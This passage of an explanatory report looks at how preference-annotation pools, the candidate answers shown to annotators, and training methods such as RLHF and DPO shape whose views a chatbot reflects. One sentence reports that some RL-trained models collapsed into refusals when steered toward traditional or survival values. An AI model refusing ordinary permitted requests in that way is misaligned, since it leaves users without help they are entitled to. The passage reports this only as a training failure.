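This ratio measures how widely a person's ratings spread within a theme, not whether they would give the same ratings again. Suppose two annotators rate five privacy prompts that range from mild to severe. One gives 80, 85, 90, 95 and 100, and the other gives 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100. If the random sets have an average variance of 1,250 for both people, their ratios are 0.04 and 1. The second annotator looks far less consistent, even though both might give exactly the same scores a week later. Li and colleagues deliberately included prompts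 with different levels of harm, so a wide spread can mean that an annotator distinguished carefully between them. The ratio may be linked with leniency because people who rate nearly everything in a theme as very harmful have little room to vary.

Ghafouri and colleagues also simulated small panels by repeatedly drawing five annotators for each prompt and counting the prompt as harmful if most of them rated it above 50. They report that filtering out inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts. But according to the appendix, removing the less consistent half of annotators changed 17 of the 150 verdicts, or 11.3 per cent. Removing the more consistent half changed 11, and the 18.6 per cent figure seems to add the two together.

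That filter removes half the pool. The two halves differ by 13.2 points in their average harm rating, so the filter would shift the overall average by about 6.6 points. Some verdicts would probably flip even if a developer removed half the annotators at random, since Li and colleagues chose mostly borderline prompts. Comparing the filtered pool with random halves would show how much of the change is due to the filter.

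Nobody has shown that filtering in this way improves a trained model. Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a model on the filtered data, and they call the effect of filtering on reward models an open question.

### Inattention and noise

Inattention could explain many of the same results. Someone who rates a greeting 10, 50 and 100 may have no preference about greetings or may not be paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistency persists among annotators who pass attention checks and are consistent on clear cases, and that it varies with content and wording. Inattention is therefore unlikely to explain all of the inconsistency, but people can concentrate on a check and then lose focus during a dull exchange. Better pay or shorter sessions might help bored annotators, but not those who have no preference to report.

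Another objection is that errors average out in a large pool. Ghafouri and colleagues answer that annotators err towards leniency, but this claim relies on the questionable ratio. The reactor prompts are better evidence against the objection, because if wording lowers the average rating by 15 points, recruiting more people won't correct that.

More complex statistical models could give each annotator a separate error rate, but Ghafouri and colleagues object that these models still treat having no preference and having one that depends on context as the same kind of noise. They accept that an annotator whose choices vary can provide useful data. Someone who chooses the warm reply in 75 per cent of contexts has a weak preference for warmth, and a developer can reasonably train on it.

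### What filtering does to representation

Filtering for consistency seems fairer than screening for agreement with the designers, because it compares each annotator only with themselves. It might still change a pool's opinions, as the 13-point gap in harm ratings suggests. The pool's demographics might barely change, since Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, education, income, politics and psychological traits hardly predicted the inconsistency ratio.

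Suppose 60 of 100 annotators have firm preferences, and 70 per cent of them favour the warm reply to the panicking speaker. The other 40 have no preference and choose at random, so support for the warm reply across the whole pool is 62 per cent. Removing those 40 gives 70 per cent, which is the correct figure for people who have a preference.

Suppose instead that the 40 each choose briskness 60 per cent of the time. Support for warmth across the whole pool is then 58 per cent, but filtering again raises it to 70 per cent. This time the filter has removed a real, if weak, difference of opinion. A single repeat would hardly distinguish the two cases, since people with this weak preference would choose the same reply twice 52 per cent of the time, and people choosing at random would do so 50 per cent of the time.

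Whether a developer should exclude annotators who give inconsistent answers depends partly on why it wants a representative pool. If the aim is to measure what the public thinks, random answers only make the measurement less accurate. But if annotators' judgements have authority because they represent the public, excluding people who waver is more like taking the vote away from undecided citizens. In political surveys, people who know more about politics tend to give more stable answers, so a consistency filter could also favour the well informed.

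Removing unsuitable prompts is safer than removing annotators. If most annotators contradict themselves when judging replies to greetings, a developer can leave greetings out or ask only whether the reply is acceptable. If inconsistent annotators must stay in the pool, the developer can publish results with and without them.

### Cheap checks

The simplest check is to show annotators some items again. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5 to 8 per cent of each person's items, with at least 20 other items between the first showing and the repeat. On a project with 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each, 500 repeats would add $250 to a cost of $5,000.

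They also recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats for anyone whose reliability the developer wants to judge. Even 20 repeats leave a margin of error of about 20 percentage points, which is too wide for a strict cut-off. At a repeat rate of 8 per cent, 15 repeats require nearly 190 judgements from each person, but Meta's Community Alignment dataset averages about 65. A pool with many people and few judgements from each is therefore badly suited to screening individuals, though it can still measure the stability of the whole dataset. One repeat from each of 1,000 annotators would estimate the overall rate of agreement to within about 3 percentage points.

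Developers can vary how they repeat a comparison to find out why annotators' answers change. The annotators in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) rated how similar two answers were on a five-point scale, then saw some pairs again in reverse order. Every repeat rating was within one point of the original. The researchers also included pairs of identical answers to catch annotators who weren't reading. To test the effect of wording, a developer can write two versions of a prompt and give them to different annotators, which adds little work beyond the writing.

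Repeating a question to annotators does not show whether they all understand it in the same way. One person may always read "helpful" as informative and another as comforting. Both would answer consistently while judging different things, so a developer also needs to ask some annotators how they interpret the instructions.

A "no view" option lets annotators say they have no preference instead of inventing one. It should be separate from "equally good", which is an opinion about the answers. Ghafouri and colleagues advise against penalising people who use it, and suggest treating heavy use as a sign that an item or its instructions are unclear. Some annotators will choose it to save effort, and others because they lack confidence in a view they hold. The developer should record who uses it and on which prompts, since a group that often abstains will have less influence on the model than its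 share of the pool suggests.

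## How do the answers shown to annotators limit what they can express?

Annotators can choose only among the answers they see. If none of them mentions faith, the data cannot show that some people wanted one that did, even if the annotators match the population perfectly. Answers sampled from chatbots in the usual way often differ in wording but express the same values. Asking a model for deliberately varied answers helps considerably, but someone still has to decide which differences to include.

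### Preferences that leave no trace

Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others secular comfort. Suppose a pool contains both groups in the right proportions, but annotators always choose between a long secular reply and a short secular one. The religious annotators pick whichever they mind less, and the developer learns only which length the pool prefers.

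More annotators would not help. If a reward model gives one weight to length and another to religious content, the difference between two answers' scores, which is all that Bradley-Terry training uses, is

r(A) − r(B) = w(length) × (difference in length) + w(religion) × (difference in religion).

If the two answers in every pair are equally secular, the last term is always zero. Any value of w(religion) then fits the data equally well, no matter how many people made the comparisons.

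Whoever chooses the answers shown to annotators has the same kind of power as a politician who controls a ballot or an agenda. If both candidates in an election support a new motorway, the result can't show that most voters oppose it, even if everyone votes. Annotators usually can't add an answer, whereas voters can at least put up their own candidate next time.

A list of options can change what people report even when they can give an answer that isn't on it. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* describes a poll that asked Americans which issue had mattered most to their vote in 2008. When interviewers read out five issues, 58 per cent chose the economy and only 8 per cent named something that wasn't on the list. When people had to answer in their own words, 35 per cent named the economy and 43 per cent gave an answer outside those five.

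### What people choose and what models offer

To find out whether chatbots' answers cover what people want, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people, 3,000 each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. They wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with a wedding toast, and showed each person 20 of them. Each prompt came with four answers. One was the default answer from Meta's Llama 3.3 model. The same model wrote the other three on request, and the researchers selected them so that two took opposite sides on a question of values and the third was balanced.

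About 70 per cent of the prompts tested one of two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey:

- Traditional values stress religion, family ties, national pride and respect for authority. Secular-rational values stress reason and individual choice, and are more open to social change.
- Survival values put economic and physical security first and go with low trust in outsiders. Self-expression values give priority to the environment, equality, tolerance and a say in decisions.

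A secular-rational or self-expression choice scored 1, a balanced choice 0.5, and a traditional or survival choice 0. Each person's score on each of the two dimensions was the average of their choices. In every country, people's scores were spread widely around the middle.

Zhang and colleagues then gave the prompts to 21 language models and had an AI judge, GPT-4o, compare each answer with the balanced one. In English, nearly all the models' scores fell on the secular-rational and self-expression sides. Only 41 per cent of the people scored at least as high as the lowest model score on each dimension. The models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less strongly, while in Hindi some gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers.

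The scores behind the 41 per cent figure leave out every case in which someone chose Llama's default answer, so the figure does not mean that the other 59 per cent disliked what the models wrote. People chose the default 61 per cent of the time in the United States, 53 per cent in Italy, 51 in France, 45 in Brazil and 35 in India. Random choices would produce 25 per cent. The default answer usually leaned towards secular-rational or self-expression values, so its popularity partly reflects them. It may also have read more naturally than answers written to illustrate a point of view.

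Leaving out those choices also makes the individual scores noisy. If the prompts were split about evenly between the two dimensions, an American's score on each is based on roughly three choices. Someone who picked at random among the three remaining answers would typically score about a quarter of the scale away from the middle. The models' scores are much less noisy because they average over many more answers. The survey is therefore good evidence that the models lean one way, but weaker evidence about how many people they fail to suit.

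### Four answers that differ on purpose

Developers usually generate candidate answers by running a model several times with some randomness in its word choice. Zhang and colleagues measured how often a set of four such answers included at least one expressing a given value. Averaged over the models, only 15 per cent of the sets contained an answer expressing traditional values, and only 30 per cent contained one expressing survival values. Increasing the randomness did not reliably help, because answers can differ in wording and still express the same values.

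If each answer independently had the same chance q of being traditional, a set of four would contain at least one traditional answer with probability 1 − (1 − q)⁴. For that probability to be 15 per cent, q would have to be about 4 per cent. Fewer than 8 per cent of pairs would then contain one traditional answer and one that isn't, and only those pairs can show which kind an annotator prefers.

Zhang and colleagues propose negatively correlated sampling as a remedy, in which including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. They ask one model to write all four answers at once, with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." This raised the share of sets with an answer expressing traditional values to 60 per cent, and the share with one expressing survival values to 53 per cent, although the instruction named neither.

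Spacing the answers out cannot explain the whole increase. If 4 per cent of answers are traditional, at most 16 per cent of sets can include one, even if no set includes two. The instruction must also have made the model write traditional answers more often.

Four ordinary samples of GPT-4o's reply to "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" all began with "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. When GPT-4o wrote four varied replies together, one suggested that the user might need a break, another offered to talk through the task, a third proposed starting with just five minutes of work, and the last remarked that life isn't all about productivity.

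### Does the choice of answers affect training?

Zhang and colleagues tested this with about 6,000 opening prompts from PRISM, comparing three sets of candidate answers for each prompt: four ordinary samples from Llama, PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and four varied answers from Llama. GPT-4o stood in for the annotators and always chose the answer that best fitted one target value. The researchers trained models on these choices, then had GPT-4o compare the trained models' answers with the untrained model's. A win rate of 50 per cent means training had no effect.

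The table gives the win rates for direct preference optimisation (DPO) on the larger of two Llama models.

| Target value | Ordinary samples, one model | Original answers, 21 models | Varied answers, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 51% | 52% | 64% |
| Traditional | 50% | 53% | 82% |
| Self-expression | 59% | 62% | 87% |
| Survival | 58% | 60% | 85% |

The simulated annotator always preferred traditional answers, yet training on ordinary samples did not make the model more traditional. A comparison reveals a preference only if the answers differ, so varied answers also helped with secular-rational and self-expression values, which the models already favoured.

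The researchers tried four training methods on two model sizes for each of the four values, or 32 combinations. Varied answers gave the highest win rate in 31 of them. The exception was steering the smaller model towards survival values by showing it ten examples. The comparison is less even for the one reinforcement learning method, because models trained that way on ordinary samples tended to collapse into refusals when the target was traditional or survival values. The researchers often had to hold those models closer to the starting model. DPO did not need different settings for the three datasets.

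The experiment tested whether training could pass on GPT-4o's preferences, whatever they were. GPT-4o both chose the answers and judged the results, so its mistakes matter less. But no human annotators took part, so the experiment does not measure how much varied answers help when people weigh values against accuracy, tone and length.

### Similar answers from different models

The results for PRISM's original answers suggest that taking answers from many models is a poor substitute for asking for varied ones. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Artificial Hivemind*, using open-ended prompts such as a request for a metaphor about time. Answers to the same prompt from two different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated prompts.

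*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that answers to unrelated prompts are too easy a comparison. Even when two answers to the same prompt expressed different ideas, their typical similarity was about 0.7. Nobody has collected a matching set of human answers, so it is unclear whether models' answers are more alike than people's.

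Answers from different models can still be too similar to give annotators a meaningful choice, whatever method annotators use to compare them. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models, and 80.5 per cent of them used a river. If annotators were shown four of these metaphors at random, all four would use a river about 42 per cent of the time, and annotators who preferred a different image could not choose one.

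Rewording the request made the metaphors more varied, as judged by measures of text similarity. With the most effective wordings, the most common idea's share fell from 48 to about 35 per cent of the answers that could be classified, but the number of distinct ideas did not clearly rise. A developer should check what kinds of answer a set contains, as Zhang and colleagues did for values, because a similarity score may improve even when the set gains no new option.

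Preference training could also narrow later candidate sets. According to research reviewed in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), annotators tend to favour answers that the model already gave a high probability before preference training, even when choosing between equally correct ones. A model trained on those choices may produce more conventional answers, including the candidates for the next round. PRISM has a similar loop on a small scale. Its later pairs of answers came from the model that the participant had just rated highest, and they were more alike than the first four answers.

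Near-duplicate answers can change which answer scores highest. Suppose 60 of 100 annotators prefer a warm reply to a brisk one, 55 prefer the warm reply to a religious one, and 80 prefer the brisk reply to the religious one. If the pool compares every pair equally often, the brisk reply wins 60 per cent of its comparisons and the warm one 57.5 per cent, so Bradley-Terry training scores the brisk reply highest. If we add a second brisk reply that annotators like exactly as much as the first, the warm reply wins 58.3 per cent and each brisk reply 56.7 per cent. The warm reply now scores highest, although no annotator's preferences have changed. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* proposes giving less weight to answers that closely resemble others, and proves that this limits the effect of near-duplicates.

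### Prompts set the agenda too

Prompts determine which subjects annotators can express a view on. For PRISM, Kirk and colleagues asked each participant for two conversations about anything, two about something important to them or their values, and two about something controversial in their community. Recipes, travel and popular culture came up more often in the unguided conversations; relationships, job searches and religion in those about values; and abortion, gender and the Israel–Palestine conflict in those about controversy.

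The type of conversation also affected which models did well. Zephyr 7B, a small open model, ranked highly in conversations about controversy but not in unguided ones, while Anthropic's Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern. The same people took part in all three types, so recruitment cannot explain the difference. PRISM's overall ranking depends partly on two thirds of its conversations being about values and controversy, a share that is unlikely to match how people ordinarily use chatbots.

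Prompts may also explain why the five countries in Zhang and colleagues' survey looked surprisingly alike. Inglehart and Welzel's dimensions separate countries clearly when people answer questions about God, abortion or national pride, but Zhang's team suspects that its own prompts were too everyday and non-political to reveal such differences. The survey is therefore poor evidence that the countries would agree about how a chatbot should discuss abortion.

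Community Alignment, the dataset that Zhang and colleagues built with varied answers, shows disagreement best on milder subjects. Llama wrote the prompts that many annotators would share, under instructions to avoid politics, physical and mental health, human rights and several other subjects. Annotators could raise some of these in their own prompts, and their instructions even suggested religion and politics, but a prompt written by one annotator seldom got judgements from others.

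Dai and Fleisig warn that hand-picked prompts may weaken any guarantee that the data represents people's preferences. A developer could instead draw prompts at random from what the target population asks. Rare but serious subjects would then need extra prompts, much as small groups need extra annotators, and weights to correct for the oversampling.

### Who decides which differences to offer?

Zhang and colleagues chose two dimensions to show that ordinary candidate sets miss even well-known disagreements. They acknowledge that two dimensions cannot capture everything people disagree about, and that covering only these two weakens their evidence for varied answers. GPT-4o's readings of the values are also imperfect: they agreed with human labels on 80 to 91 per cent of the survey's answers and, for the two dimensions, on 86 and 78 per cent of a sample of PRISM comparisons.

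Four answers can show every combination of only two yes-or-no differences, such as religious or secular and warm or brisk. Ten such differences produce 1,024 combinations. Because training pools comparisons across prompts, a developer can vary different things on different prompts, but must still decide which differences to include. An instruction to represent "diverse values" leaves that decision to the model, which may not vary the answers in ways the public would consider diverse.

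The public can help decide which options a survey offers. Before their main survey, Zhang and colleagues ran a smaller study with about 200 people in each country. Participants judged ready-made answers to ten prompts and could describe a different one if none suited them, then wrote their own preferred answers to four more. The results helped the researchers decide which dimensions to test. Pew Research Center similarly recommends asking an open question first and basing the list of options on the most common replies. This approach finds common preferences more reliably than rare ones, so the list may still omit a small group's preferred answer.

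A developer can show annotators an answer without committing to train a model that gives it. The developer may still refuse to show some answers, such as instructions for a robbery, but should then state which ones it has ruled out, because no one can tell this from the annotators' choices.

Annotators can also signal that a set of answers lacks what they want. Someone who rates four answers 12, 10, 9 and 5 out of 100 ranks them in the same order as someone who rates them 92, 90, 89 and 85, so a dataset that keeps only the ranking loses the fact that the first person disliked all four. A "none of these" button would record that, and a box for writing a better answer would show what to offer next time.

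## Does training on a representative pool produce a representative model?

Even if the pool matches the population perfectly, standard training can produce a model that gives the majority's answer 98 per cent of the time when annotators are split 60–40. Standard training also loses much of the information about how strongly people feel. Other methods can protect small groups, give answers in proportion to people's views or adapt to each user. Most of them require more information about the annotators, and some of these aims conflict.

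### From 60 per cent to 98 per cent

Suppose 60 per cent of a representative pool prefers answer A and 40 per cent prefers answer B. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores put A ahead by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405. The scores preserve the split at this stage, because a lead of 0.405 means that 60 per cent of annotators prefer A.

The minority's share shrinks when the developer trains the language model to give high-scoring answers. A penalty for departing from the starting model limits how far this training goes. If λ is the weight of the penalty, the best trade-off between score and penalty is

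new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(score / λ).

In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) explain that direct preference optimisation (DPO) relies on the same formula. If the starting model gives A and B equally often and λ is 0.1, the odds of A become 1.5 to the power 10, or about 58 to 1, so the trained model gives A about 98 per cent of the time.

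| Split in the pool | A's share with λ = 1 | A's share with λ = 0.5 | A's share with λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51–49 | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| 55–45 | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 60–40 | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 73–27 | 73% | 88% | Over 99.9% |

With a penalty weight λ of 1, the trained model reproduces the pool's shares only if the starting model gives both answers equally often. If the starting model gives A 1 per cent of the time, training with a λ of 0.1 raises A's share to only 37 per cent, although most people prefer A. Without the penalty, as Kim, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025), the model always gives the majority's answer, however small the majority.

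Training exaggerates sampling error in the same way. A random pool of 300 people from an evenly divided public could split 55.7 to 44.3 by chance, a result at the edge of the margin of error. With a λ of 0.1, the model would give one of two equally popular answers 91 per cent of the time. Balancing the pool's demographics, as the Hard Panel and Soft Panel did, does not prevent this.

When 60 per cent of people prefer answer A and 40 per cent prefer B, giving A nearly every time is not necessarily a mistake. If people are satisfied only when they get the answer they prefer, always giving A satisfies 60 per cent of them. Choosing at random, with A 60 per cent of the time and B the rest, satisfies only 52 per cent (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). The stronger objection to always giving A is that the same people may be in the minority on many prompts, and would then almost never get what they want.

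### Few people's first choice

With more than two answers, the model may settle on one that hardly anybody ranks first. Suppose 100 people compare a short, a medium and a long summary:

- 40 prefer the long one, then the medium, then the short.
- 40 prefer the short one, then the medium, then the long.
- 20 prefer the medium one, and half of them put the long one second.

The medium summary beats each of the others by 60 to 40, while the long and short ones tie. The Borda count is a voting rule that gives an option one point for every option a voter ranks below it, so the medium summary gets 120 points and the others get 90 each.

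When annotators compare every pair of answers equally often, Bradley-Terry training ranks the answers in the same order as the Borda count. The best-fitting scores make each answer's predicted number of wins equal its actual number, because otherwise raising or lowering the answer's score would improve the fit. A higher score means more predicted wins, so the answer with the most wins must have the highest score. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that pooled training follows the Borda count even when differences between annotators are hidden from the model. In the example, the medium summary's score is ln 1.5 higher than each of the other two. If the model starts out writing each kind of summary equally often, training with a λ of 0.1 makes it write medium summaries 97 per cent of the time, although only 20 people in 100 rank them first.

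Whether that is a good result depends on how strongly people feel. Suppose everyone rates their favourite 10, and the 20 people who like medium summaries best rate both others 5. If the other 80 rate the medium summary 9 and their least favourite 0, it averages 9.2, against 5 for each of the others, so it is a good compromise. If they rate it 1 instead, it averages only 2.8. People who always pick the answer they rate higher would make the same comparisons in both cases. Shirali and colleagues use a similar example to show that DPO can promote mediocre answers.

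People choose less consistently when their preference is weak, so comparisons contain some information about strength. But the Bradley-Terry curve flattens out, so very strong preferences look much like fairly strong ones. Someone whose scores for two answers differ by 4 picks the higher-scoring one 98 per cent of the time, and doubling the difference raises this only to 99.97 per cent.

Near-duplicate answers can change the Borda winner, and so can small changes in how often annotators see each answer. In one example from Shirali and colleagues, raising a third answer's share of the candidates from 2 to 4 per cent changed which of the other two came first, even with unlimited data. They also estimated groups' preferences from 1,519 Pew survey questions. Changing how often each option appeared could alter the Borda ranking for 306 of them and the winner for 136.

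### How much satisfaction can training lose?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss by a method's distortion, a concept from voting theory:

distortion = best achievable average satisfaction / average satisfaction with the trained model, in the worst case.

A distortion of 1 means no loss, and a distortion of 2 means that people could end up with half the satisfaction they might have had. Gölz and colleagues assume that each person assigns each answer a value between 0 and 1, and chooses x over y with probability σ(β × (value of x − value of y)). β measures how reliably choices follow preferences, and is unrelated to the training penalty λ. If people choose an answer they value at 0 over one they value at 1 in 1 per cent of cases, β is ln 99, or about 4.6.

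For large β and plenty of data, the bounds are:

| Method | No penalty | With a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible with one comparison per person | About β/2 | About β/2 |
| Nash learning from human feedback | About β/2 | About β/2 |
| RLHF and DPO | Between about β and β²/4 | Can grow exponentially with β, or without limit |

At a β of 4.6, the exact bound on distortion for Nash learning is 2.34, while RLHF without a penalty could have a distortion of up to 5.5. Instead of scoring each answer separately, Nash learning searches for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix would beat in head-to-head comparisons. The permitted mixes include the one with the highest average satisfaction. The chosen mix can't lose to it, which limits how much lower its average satisfaction can be. But Nash learning does not preserve minorities' shares. Kim and colleagues show that, without a penalty,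 it also gives the majority's answer every time when there are only two answers.

Some loss is unavoidable because different populations can produce the same comparisons. Suppose 19 per cent of people value answer X at 1 and every other answer at 0, and the other 81 per cent value X at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. At a β of 4.6, the minority almost always picks X, but the majority picks another answer over X only 61 per cent of the time. Every comparison therefore splits about 50–50, so the totals don't distinguish X from the other answers, even though X would give an average satisfaction of 0.19 and any other answer only 0.08.

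RLHF's much worse results with a penalty have another cause. Suppose most comparisons involve answer C, which the starting model hardly ever gives. The scores for A and B then mainly reflect how often people prefer each one to C. If the penalty keeps C rare, the model will mostly answer A or B, and their scores may rank them in the wrong order.

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) shows that the exponential loss comes from this mismatch, not from disagreement itself. When the compared answers come from the starting model, a version of RLHF that caps extreme scores has distortion at most proportional to β, which no method can improve on by more than a constant factor. Unless the mismatch is extreme, it increases the loss only moderately.

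This largely answers the objection that RLHF fails whenever people disagree, at least if the aim is average satisfaction. It also creates a dilemma for developers, because deliberately varied answers reveal more of what people want but may differ from what the starting model usually produces. Training a new model on PRISM, whose answers came from 21 models, probably creates some mismatch too.

### What more can annotators reveal?

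Shirali and colleagues prove that, without any information about who made which judgement, no method can reliably rank answers by their average value to the population, however many comparisons it has. They then ask what extra information would make possible.

Linking even two judgements by the same person helps show whether annotators differ from one another or are each inconsistent. Suppose 60 per cent of judgements favour A. If every annotator picks A 60 per cent of the time, two judgements by one person will both favour A 36 per cent of the time. If 60 per cent of annotators always pick A, both will favour it 60 per cent of the time. Shirali and colleagues use such patterns to estimate how much the strength of preference varies between people, and then make an approximate correction to DPO. Annotators don't have to judge the same pair twice, because a model can learn the pattern from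 linked judgements on different prompts.

A more demanding design divides the population into types with similar preferences and has someone from every type judge every pair. The developer can then recover the average by training only on the pairs where all the types agree. If type u's score for A exceeds its score for B by d(u), and the types choose independently, then

P(all choose A) / P(all choose B) = exp(sum of d(u) over all types).

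The logarithm of this ratio is the number of types multiplied by the average difference, which is what the developer wants to know. But the method discards every pair on which the types disagree. If ten types chose at random, they would all agree on only about one pair in 500. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any method of this kind that reliably finds the best model must discard every such pair.

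A simulation tested the approach with three types of annotator, who liked long, short and medium-length answers. On held-out pairs, DPO's ranking agreed with the true average 67.4 per cent of the time when each label came from a random type, and 71.7 per cent when training used only unanimous labels. But all three types labelled each pair repeatedly until they agreed, which would be expensive with real people. A cheaper alternative is to train a separate reward model for each type, average their scores and use the averages to relabel the data. This uses every judgement, but the developer must know each annotator's type.

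### Guarantees for every group

A model can do well on average and still serve one group badly. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) offers a method for products that have some information about their users and can answer them differently. The method keeps a mix of answers for each group and gives each user a blend of their groups' mixes. Groups may overlap, because each comparison updates the mixes for all of the annotator's groups.

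With enough data, the method achieves the β/2 bound for every group at once, with each group's satisfaction measured against what the best single mix for that group would give. It needs only one comparison per person, but requires group labels for both annotators and users. Reaching the same accuracy for a group that makes up 1 per cent of the population takes a pool ten times as large as for a group that makes up 10 per cent. Adding more groups increases the required pool size relatively little.

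Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on two sets of ratings, using them to simulate one comparison per person. The first set came from 3,369 people who had rated four coffees. Its six groups included everyone together and groups based on age, expertise and gender. For the second set, Claude Haiku 4.5 played sixteen kinds of people and rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" The researchers combined its ratings into 1,497 artificial respondents. The table gives the distortion for the worst-served group, averaged over many runs and measured on ratings the methods had not used.

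| Method | Coffee | Answers about the sky |
|---|---|---|
| Groupwise method | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Same method, without groups | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| No training, all options equally likely | 1.12 | 1.74 |

In the coffee study, both methods that ignored groups raised average satisfaction but left the worst-served group worse off than with no training. Training on a sample of the whole population can therefore harm some members of that population. The random option did much worse in the second study, partly because two of the six answers were factually wrong.

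Neither study trained a language model or included standard RLHF, so the results may not carry over to a working chatbot. The researchers also chose the coffee groups by judgement after looking at part of the data. Groups help only if membership predicts what people want. When members share a favourite answer, distortion can approach 1, but when membership reveals nothing about preferences, the worst-case guarantee is no better than β/2. Earlier studies found only a weak link between demographics and judgements, which suggests that grouping by age and gender alone may often help little.

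### Choosing an aim

The survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes three ways a model can represent a population: presenting a range of views, adopting a particular view on request, and matching the spread of views in the population. It adds that developers must say whose preferences define success, since a model can match a population's overall spread while misrepresenting particular groups.

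The pool's make-up does not determine this choice. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites a study by Ali and colleagues in which the rating scale, the training method and the way disagreement was handled all affected the model's behaviour, as did the annotators' demographics. The table applies five possible aims to the 60–40 example.

| Aim | What the model gives | What the pool must provide |
|---|---|---|
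| Highest average satisfaction | A, unless B's supporters care more than 1.5 times as much | The right proportions, and evidence of how strongly people feel |
| The majority's choice | Always A | The right proportions, and enough people to decide close splits |
| The best result for the worst-off group | A and B equally often if the stakes are equal, or a compromise | Group labels and enough people from each group |
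| Proportional answers | A 60% of the time, B 40% | The right proportions, preferably with several annotators per comparison |
| Separate models | A for some users, B for others | People of every kind, usually with group labels or several judgements each |

Matching the majority's choice is the easiest aim with ordinary data, because a developer can reduce each comparison to the majority's verdict before training. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) reports that Hollender and Kraiczy also found a way to reweight Bradley-Terry training so that its ranking respects majorities. Neither approach accounts for a minority that cares far more than the majority does.

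Shirali and colleagues favour the average partly because comparisons cannot show who is worst off. A comparison shows how much more one person values A than B, but not whether that person is better off with B than somebody else is with A. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, only a weighted average gives a ranking that doesn't depend on such unknowns. A developer that wants to help the worst-off group therefore needs additional data, such as ratings on a common scale, and must assume that people use the scale in the same way.

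The average also relies on the doubtful assumption that more consistent choices reflect stronger preferences, so a careful annotator with mild views can look like a careless one with strong views. Equal weights may not produce the highest average either. According to *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), RLHF only ensures that the effects of small changes in the training data's weights cancel out on average. Giving some data more weight could still make people more satisfied overall. Shirali and colleagues accept that choosing the aim is a matter for society and policy, and that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people extra weight.

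It is hard to make a model's answers proportional to people's first choices using comparisons alone, because populations with different first choices can produce the same comparison results. Kim and colleagues use the fact that an answer's share of first choices cannot exceed its share of support in its worst head-to-head contest. Their method makes each answer's probability proportional to that limit. In the summary example, the limits are 40 per cent for long summaries, 40 for short and 60 for medium, so the model would write them 29, 29 and 43 per cent of the time. The true first-choice shares are 40, 40 and 20 per cent, so the result is imperfect but much closer than writing medium summaries 97 per cent of the time.

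Kim and colleagues tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. Its recommendations beat a randomly chosen film 60 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for RLHF. But every film got, on average, at least about half the share its supporters would justify, whereas RLHF gave some films no share. Kim and colleagues also prove that no method can both guarantee minorities a share and always choose an answer that beats every other by majority vote.

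In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train several reward models so that, for each comparison, the share of models preferring an answer matches the share of annotators who prefer it. The method needs no names or group labels, but it needs several annotators for each comparison. On four datasets with averages of 3.5 to 10 annotators per comparison, two to four reward models matched the splits better than any single model that always sided with the majority could. This is a weak test, since a single Bradley-Terry model can also predict a 60–40 split. But with several reward models, the developer can keep the views separate by training a language model on each. It can then show users several answers, let them choose a model, or pick a model at random.

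Random choice suits stories and pictures better than advice, because a user who asks the same question twice may get conflicting advice. The researchers warn that on highly contested or sensitive subjects, a neutral answer may be better than one that reflects how the public is divided.

Separate models are attractive because they avoid many of these compromises. Even the best model for PRISM's US sample was people's top choice only 45 per cent of the time. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) describes methods that learn a user's preferences from a few well-chosen comparisons or from conversation. Most need to know which judgements came from the same annotator, but Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, find the main directions of disagreement in anonymous data and then place each new user along them. They have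 so far tested this only on simulated control tasks, not chatbots.

If a model is personalised to each user, the pool must contain enough people like that user, but their share of the pool matters much less, so a diverse pool is more useful than a strictly representative one. Personalised models may reinforce users' existing biases, and personalisation cannot settle rules that have to be the same for everyone.

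## Should the public judge general principles instead of single answers?

A developer can ask a representative sample what rules a chatbot should follow, then have a model apply them. Each participant has more influence than someone who compares answers one pair at a time, and the developer needs far fewer judgements. But general rules can be interpreted in many ways, so people may approve a rule and dislike how the model applies it. Experiments by Anthropic and OpenAI suggest that the public should judge both the rules and a sample of the resulting answers. Participants did not approve the finished rules in either experiment.

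### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

Anthropic's employees normally write the principles that an AI judge applies in the company's constitutional AI training. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, which studies how the public can shape AI, asked US adults to write them instead. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024) describes the process.

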